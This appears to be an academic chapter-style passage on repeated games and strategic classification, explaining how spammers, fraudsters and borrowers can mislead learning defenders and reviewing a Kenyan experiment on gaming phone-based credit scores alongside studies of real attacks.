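Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had pairs of people play the same game for money, for between one and five rounds. For a fully rational player who knows the number of rounds, hiding the secret until the last round and then using it is optimal with two or three rounds, but leaking a little of it earlier is slightly better with four or five. The table gives average gains per round on the scale used here, including those of a control group in which neither player knew the secret.

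| Rounds | Theory | Informed players | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.309 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.210 |

The informed players' advantage mostly shrank as the games got longer, as the theory predicts. They couldn't hide the secret completely, and their opponents chose the right column more often than chance. Still, the informed players always earned more than the control group, so knowing the secret didn't hurt them, even though they couldn't ignore it. Five rounds is a short game, and these players had far less practice than a professional fraudster.

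### What the limit of one quarter depends on

An attacker can mislead a learning defender only if the secret stays the same from round to round. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, study a game in which the hidden state can change between rounds. If the state is redrawn each round with equal odds, the informed player can treat each round as a one-shot game and wins half the time. A fraudster who buys a new batch of card details every morning is in this position, because the bank can learn nothing about today's attempts from yesterday's.

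Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the defender with a series of defenders who each care only about their own round, as when a provider tunes a filter only for today's mail. Aumann and Maschler's limit still holds if each defender sees all past actions exactly. If the defenders see past actions imperfectly, the attacker can sometimes get a strictly higher payoff than against a single long-lived defender.

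Players must also judge the game by its long-run average payoff. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows how far this requirement can be relaxed. It also points out that under some other ways of adding up payoffs the game has no value, so what each side can secure depends on which strategy is fixed first.

The most doubtful assumption for spam and fraud is that the game is zero-sum. Under this assumption, the bank in the example knows that whatever hurts the fraudster helps the bank, so the fraudster can't trick it into a choice by misleading it about how that choice affects them both.

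### Pretending to want something else

Suppose an email provider can inspect either the links or the attachments in each message, and one spammer can attack through either. The spammer gains 1 from any successful attack, while the provider loses 1 if the attack came through a link and 10 if it came through an attachment. The provider commits to an inspection rate for each, and the spammer uses whichever the provider inspects less. If the provider knew the spammer's payoffs, it would inspect attachments slightly more than half the time. The spammer would then use links, about half the attacks would succeed, and the provider would lose about 0.5 per attack.

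A provider that doesn't know the payoffs has to learn by trying different inspection rates. The spammer can exploit this by acting as if a successful attachment were worth 3. It sends attachments until the provider inspects them more than three quarters of the time, and only then switches to links, which now get through about 75 per cent of the time. The provider loses about 0.75 per attack but sees no reason to change because, as far as it can tell, inspecting attachments any less would bring them back, and it would then lose at least 2.5 per attack.

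The trick would backfire in a zero-sum game. If the provider lost 1 either way, it would be content to let the spammer keep sending attachments and would inspect almost three quarters of them. The spammer would have to keep sending them and would earn about 0.25 per attack instead of 0.5.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) models a follower that consistently acts as if it had different payoffs, so that the leader learns the false ones. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) ask which false payoffs the follower should imitate to make the leader's algorithm settle on the strategy that is best for the follower's true payoffs. Earlier work had assumed that the follower chooses from a finite list of payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always compute optimal or nearly optimal false payoffs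 without such a list, in several versions of the learning process.

In *Imitative Follower Deception*, the leader plans for imitation by committing beforehand to a strategy for each type of follower it might appear to face. It chooses these strategies knowing that followers will imitate whichever type gives them the highest payoff. Alternatively, the leader can avoid learning from the follower and guard against a range of possible payoffs, as in the one-shot models with uncertain costs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) notes that this removes the concern about manipulation but produces weaker strategies.

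### A feigned budget

In Version A of the threshold example, where everyone can raise their score, a learner with a threshold of 7 accepted 60 per cent of people instead of 50. It learned from this that the budget was 3 instead of 2, and raised the threshold to 8.

If people know which round the learner will examine, those with true scores between 4 and 5 stay where they are in that round. The learner accepts exactly 50 per cent of cases, concludes that the budget is 2 and leaves the threshold at 7. From the next round on, the same people move up to 7, and 10 per cent of all cases pass wrongly in every round until the learner examines another one. True labels from the examined round would not reveal the deception, because the learner makes no mistakes in that round.

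These people lose little by feigning. If the budget is 3, acceptance is worth 3, and someone with a score of 4.5 spends 2.5 to reach the threshold, for a profit of 0.5. By feigning, they give up that profit once and then earn 0.5 in every later round.

A learner that expects the feint may do better to ignore what it sees. Suppose the budget is 3 with probability 60 per cent and otherwise 2. A trusting learner always ends up with a threshold of 7 and an average error of 6 per cent in later rounds. A learner that sets the threshold at 8 whatever it sees has an average error of 4 per cent.

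If people with a budget of 3 always acted as if it were 2, the learner would lose nothing. A threshold of 7 would admit all the good cases and none of the bad ones, and the good cases would need less effort to get in than at 8. The harm comes from the rounds that the learner doesn't examine. Examining every round therefore defeats this feint, but it would not help the email provider, whose spammer behaves consistently.

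### Learning slowly on purpose

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose a remedy that also works against consistent imitation. They assume that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm but discounts the future, valuing a gain in the next round at γ < 1 times the same gain now. If the learner waits long enough before acting on the attacker's behavior, an attacker who deceives it gives up something now for a heavily discounted reward.

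Suppose that no payoff in a round exceeds 1 and the learner waits D rounds. Everything the attacker could gain by influencing the learner is then worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ).

The attacker will not give up more than this amount to mislead the learner. A delay of (1 / (1 − γ)) × ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) rounds is enough to keep the amount below ε. For ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 rounds if γ is 0.99.

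Small deceptions remain worthwhile for the attacker, so the learner also needs an algorithm that tolerates slightly wrong responses. Haghtalab and colleagues give one for each of several games. In strategic classification, their regret bound still grows as T^(3/4), as it can with short-sighted spammers, but is multiplied by the fourth root of 1 / (1 − γ), which is only about 3.2 when γ is 0.99. A learner can create the delay by holding its rule fixed for a batch of rounds and updating between batches. It normally has to know γ to choose the batch length, but Haghtalab and colleagues also give methods for security games and pricing that work without knowing it.

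The threshold example shows how much error waiting adds. Suppose the budget is 3 for 100 rounds and one attacker controls all the bad cases. The learner starts at 7, examines the first round, and acts on it after 1, 22 or 98 rounds. The table gives the average error over the 100 rounds.

| Attacker's discount factor | Acts after 1 round | After 22 rounds | After 98 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about today) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
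| 0.9 | 9.9% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The learner must wait 22 rounds to make an attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 behave honestly. Against a short-sighted attacker, the same wait multiplies the error by 22. A very patient attacker behaves honestly only if the learner waits 98 rounds, and by then the learner can prevent almost none of the loss.

### Attackers who never forget

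A patient attacker plans for future rounds, but an attacker can also respond to what the learner did in earlier ones. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define a form of regret that accounts for these responses. It compares the learner's total loss with the loss under another strategy, including how opponents would have changed their behaviour in every later round. Stackelberg regret includes only their response in the same round.

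Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that this regret per round will shrink to zero if opponents remember everything. For example, an attacker might look at the learner's first filter and decide on that basis whether to attack heavily forever or not at all. The learner can't know beforehand which filter will provoke the attacker, and changing the filter later won't change the attacker's decision.

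Limiting opponents' memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because they can use their own recent moves as a record of older events. Liu and colleagues instead assume that memory fades exponentially. If the last L rounds are the same, differences in earlier events can change the probability of any action by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − g^(L+1)), where g is below 1. With g = 1/2, events more than nine rounds ago change a probability by at most about 0.1 per cent. Regret per round can then approach zero if the strategies in the comparison also forget and change slowly. But one of their algorithms must solve an optimisation problem that may be intractable, and another works only if the opponents change their strategies slowly as well.

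### Whether to react fast or slowly

Haghtalab and colleagues' advice contradicts the case for fast retraining. Refitting every two hours helps a learner if spammers can't keep up, but it also lets a patient spammer benefit quickly from misleading data. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses a follower who scores each action by its record so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and chooses the action with the highest score. A fast-updating filter could be such a follower, with the spammer as leader. The leader first makes one action do well, then switches to moves against which that action does badly. A spammer could make a lenient version of the filter look good by holding back spam whenever that version is in use. The paper proves that the leader earns more this way than from any fixed commitment, but only in games that meet certain conditions.

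Whether the defender should learn quickly or slowly depends partly on how patient attackers are. The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that an attacker will still be active in the next round. If a provider closes a tenth of spam accounts every day, and closing an account puts the spammer out of business, γ is at most 0.9 from day to day. But a spammer who opens a new account the next morning and faces the same filter keeps the benefit of any earlier deception, so their γ may be close to 1.

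Attackers may also need to coordinate to mislead the learner. Suppose 1,000 people face the learner in the feigned-budget example, and one person with a score of 4.5 stays out alone. The learner then sets the threshold at 7.99 instead of 8, which that person still can't reach, so they give up 0.5 and gain nothing. Unconnected college applicants have this problem, but a large spam operation that controls most of the bad cases doesn't. When there are many small, independent attackers, reacting quickly is less risky for the learner.

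Finally, the learner can't react before it has reliable information. A bank that hears about fraud 30 days after the payment already has a delay of 30 daily rounds. That is long enough to deter the attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 in the table, so the bank has no reason to wait longer. If labels are scarce rather than late, the learner can keep secret which rounds it examines. If it examines each round with probability 1/10 in the 100-round example and acts at once, the attacker can't tell when to behave honestly, and can exploit the low threshold for only ten rounds on average before the learner notices. The average error is then about 1 per cent, however patient the attacker is.

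## Which game real attackers play

Most of the attackers discussed so far existed only in models or simulations, where they behaved as the learner's theory predicted. The most direct evidence about real people comes from an experiment in Kenya. Researchers measured how hard it was for people to change their behaviour, built a rule that took this difficulty into account, and then paid people to game it. Records of actual fraud and network intrusions cover more dangerous attackers but are harder to interpret.

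### Measuring the cost of gaming a rule

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi tried an app that imitated these lenders. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding at the time.

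Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans. Instead, the app paid people each week according to its prediction of their income, intelligence or some other trait. The researchers had already collected the true answers, so they could measure the error in each payment. Sending more texts could change someone's payment but not their income, so doing it to raise the payment was gaming.

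The app paid α + β·x for behaviour x. The model assumes that someone whose natural behaviour is x₀ chooses x to maximise

α + β·x − ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀),

where the matrix C holds the costs of changing each behaviour. The best choice is x = x₀ + C⁻¹β. For a single behaviour with cost c and a payment of β cents per action, this means β / c extra actions a week. Because the cost is quadratic, each extra text is more of a nuisance than the one before.

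To estimate the costs, the researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour at a time. One offer was 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week, up to 250 shillings. In other weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed how people used their phones when they had nothing to gain by changing their behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), adds that focus groups first looked for the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and that the researchers told participants about these when they joined. People gaming a real lender would have time to discover them.

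The table shows some of the estimated costs. The last column applies the formula to a payment of 1 cent per action.

| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Participants who said they were good with technology found it 9 per cent easier than others to change their behaviour. Overall, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

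These differences matter more to the learner than how hard the behaviour is to change on average. If a rule led everyone to send 29 extra texts, the learner could subtract them and lose no accuracy, just as it could raise the threshold to 7 in Version A of the threshold example. But if some people send 20 extra and others 40, it can't tell someone who is gaming the rule from someone who naturally texts a lot. Björkegren and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easiest to change also varied most between people once money was at stake. When they left unexplained differences in ability out of their model, it predicted the performance of published rules no better than assuming that nobody would respond.

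The study's "strategy-robust" rule can keep behaviours that are easy to change but gives them less weight. Excluding them all would waste information. The phone's average battery level, for example, was one of the best predictors of the traits and also one of the easier behaviours to manipulate.

### What knowing the costs was worth

The researchers compared the robust rule with one produced by LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops weak predictors, and limited both rules to three behaviours. To predict income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The robust rule added 0.542 cents per call but subtracted only 0.107 per text sent. It subtracted 0.121 for each evening text instead of counting texts received.

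Cutting the weight on a behaviour reduces the effect of gaming it, because people change the behaviour less and each change has less effect on the payment. Reducing the weight on texts sent from 0.395 to 0.107 therefore cuts that effect to about a fourteenth of its original size.

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers assigned the rules at random. They told some people only which trait the app rewarded, and gave others the full formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across all traits.

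| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data, when nobody had a reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Using the measured costs reduced the error of a published rule by 11 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Neither rule was accurate, because phone use predicted these traits poorly even without gaming. It explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income.

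Publishing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. Switching to the robust rule at the same time would have limited the rise to 9 per cent. Measuring costs removed an estimated 59 per cent of the loss from publication, with a standard error of 19 percentage points.

Even so, the secret standard rule was more accurate than the published robust one. In this experiment, secrecy improved accuracy more than knowing people's costs did. People who saw no formula often guessed badly, and their average change in a behaviour went against the reward in 61 per cent of cases. When people saw the formula, the average change went in the rewarded direction in 75 per cent of cases. Ghalme and colleagues had found that secrecy increased a lender's error, probably because their lender had made its rule stricter, expecting good applicants to adapt. The Kenyan rules did not depend on such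 adaptation.

The experiment also made secrecy more effective than it would be in a real market. Each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas a lender's customers can share what they learn for years. Nobody in the experiment received a secret challenge about a trait after seeing a formula for it.

### How people departed from the model

The model predicted that publishing the standard rule would raise that rule's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. By these predictions, knowing the costs should have reduced the error by $3.76, but it reduced the error by only $0.51, about a seventh as much.

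One explanation is that people did not exploit the standard rule as fully as perfect optimisers would. They may have missed opportunities or decided that the extra money wasn't worth the trouble. But the model may also have exaggerated the differences in people's ability to game the rule. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the app also never paid less than 50 or more than 1,000 shillings, so a determined participant had less to gain than under a purely linear rule.

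Rough cost estimates can also be enough. A group of 171 people, including academics, research assistants and American online workers, guessed how Kenyans would respond to various payments. Costs estimated from these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation of published rules, the estimated costs still gave about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave in predicting income, but no improvement in predicting intelligence.

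Another simulation, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a learner who thought changing behaviour was twice as costly as it was and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. This learner's average squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a learner who knew the true costs and 3,961 for ordinary regression. The researchers chose this example to show how badly ordinary regression can fail, so a gap this large isn't typical. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that a small mistake about costs can ruin a classifier in some populations, but these simulations show that in others a rough estimate is far better than ignoring costs.

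In simulations with the Kenyan data, a standard rule retrained on each round's responses performed about as well as the robust rule after roughly four rounds, without any measurement of costs. Its performance then declined, so a company that judged retraining by the first few rounds would have been too optimistic. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

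A learner might not need repeated contact with the same people to measure their costs. The online appendix describes a test that kept only one randomly chosen week for each participant, as if each had applied for a loan once. The estimates, averaged over many such draws, had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones. That correlation overstates how accurate the method would be for a lender with one observation per person, because the average uses far more data than the lender would have, and any single draw gives noisier estimates.

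A more serious limit is that the participants were volunteers who could earn at most about $10 a week, and the researchers could pay them to reveal their costs. An email provider can't recruit spammers for a similar study. The experiment is also closer to Version A, in which everyone can move, than to Version B, in which only the bad cases can, so it is better evidence about borrowers who tidy up their records than about criminals.

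### Records of real attacks

Criminals do attack the lenders that the app imitated. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied one lender's loan approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data and work out its algorithm. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

This fraudster began with partial knowledge and spent resources to improve it, like Lowd and Meek's spammer. He was also patient enough to spend months preparing. But he collected all his profit at once, so the lender could learn little from the attack while it was happening.

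Most evasion seems to be less sophisticated than the attacks researchers often simulate, which use gradients to show how small changes to each feature would affect the classifier's output. Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from universities and industry, summed up their view of practice as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

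*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a system's internal calculations, and its operators don't let them submit traffic to see how it is classified. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

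These observations suggest that fully informed attackers are unusual, but they don't show that attackers act irrationally. Someone who can get past a detector with a blind change has no reason to develop a cleverer one. If the detector improved, the same attacker might search more carefully. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could do this without gradients, by running random trials and keeping the best results.

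The records are also biased towards crude attacks, because operators mostly study the attacks they catch. Suppose a detector stops 95 per cent of 900 crude attacks and 20 per cent of 100 skilful ones. Skilful attacks then make up about 2 per cent of the attacks it blocks and records (20 of 875), but 64 per cent of those it misses (80 of 125).

This bias is more serious when missed attacks are less likely to be noticed. A cardholder will usually complain about a payment they didn't make, and someone who receives spam can report it. But an intruder who copies files without disturbing anything may never be detected. We should therefore be more cautious about claims that sophisticated attacks are absent from networks than about similar claims for card fraud.

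A classifier's record is also a poor guide to how quickly attackers adapt, because a loss of accuracy may have nothing to do with them, as in the tests that Brückner and colleagues ran on several years of real mail. An experiment can separate manipulation from other causes by giving only some people a reason to manipulate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites one in which an Indonesian census asked some households, but not others, whether they owned a flat-screen television. In a follow-up survey, reported ownership was 16 per cent lower among the households that had been asked, apparently because people wanted to seem poorer. They could guess which answer would help them without knowing the formula for allocating benefits.

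Enforcement can teach people how to evade a rule. The same paper cites research on a Chilean ban on selling an endangered fish, in which more frequent inspections helped some vendors learn how inspectors operated and avoid them. A defender who measured only the vendors' first response would have overestimated the inspections' lasting effect.

### When a defence is worth using

If most inputs are honest and most attacks are crude, a stronger classifier may do more harm than good. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* works out when attacking and defending are worthwhile. It assumes that an attacker pays for each attempt, earns a reward for each success and may suffer a penalty for each failure. Attacking is worthwhile if the success rate is above

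(cost per attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

If an attempt costs 0.01, success earns 1 and failure carries no penalty, attacking is profitable when more than 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If each failure also costs the attacker a stolen card worth 1, more than half must succeed. The paper argues that penalties and running costs are usually small compared with the reward, so a rational attacker will nearly always attack.

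That conclusion ignores how initial costs, such as those of gathering information or copying the defender's model, might deter an attacker. The model includes these costs, but the attacker incurs them even if they decide not to attack, so they can't affect the decision. In practice, an attacker might well choose an easier target before incurring them. This could be one reason why elaborate attacks are rare even when each attempt costs almost nothing.

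The defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a robust one, such as an adversarially trained network. If the two cost the same to run and all mistakes are equally bad, the robust classifier is better when the share of attacked inputs is above

accuracy lost on unaltered inputs / (accuracy lost on unaltered inputs + accuracy gained on attacked inputs).

For one well-known pair of image classifiers, the paper puts this threshold at about 17 per cent. Attackers may be able to reach far fewer inputs, perhaps only 1 per cent. In that case the defender should use the ordinary classifier even if it knows that every input within the attackers' reach will be an attack. The paper concludes that the maximum share of inputs attackers can reach may matter more in practice than any other parameter.

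The result depends on the assumption that all mistakes are equally bad. With the same two classifiers and attacks on 1 per cent of inputs, the robust one is worth using if missing an attack is more than about 20 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. A photo-sorting service is unlikely to meet that condition, but a system that protects a bank's payments easily could.

The Kenyan robust rule's error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's when nobody gamed it, but 51 cents lower when people could see the formula. On average, the robust rule is therefore better if people can see the formula more than about 13 per cent of the time. A lender that thinks its secret formula might leak could reasonably use the robust rule as a precaution.

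### Matching the game to the attacker

Repeated play describes most of these situations better than a single round does. Spammers send mail every day, borrowers return for more loans, and the Kenyan fraudster could test the lender's algorithm for months. According to Björkegren and colleagues, companies commonly respond by keeping their rules secret and retraining them from time to time.

Both sides have partial information, as the researchers and the participants in Kenya showed. For a defender who cares about average losses, this favours rough estimates of attackers' costs, corrected as evidence arrives, over an exact equilibrium calculated from payoffs that nobody knows exactly.

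A defender that can't tolerate even one failure faces a different problem. If a detector stops 99 per cent of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. For this defender, the most capable attacker matters most, even if such attackers are rare and most others are crude. The defender also can't count on learning from its mistakes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* notes that a social media company may need years to find out that foreign actors have gamed its ranking of posts.

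In such cases the game is in effect played once, even if the attacker has practised for months, so it makes more sense to prepare for the worst plausible attacker. A single business may need both approaches. A lender can use measured costs and regular retraining for borrowers who send a few extra texts to improve their scores. Against someone who has already worked out the algorithm, a daily limit on lending to new accounts may protect the lender better than a more accurate classifier.
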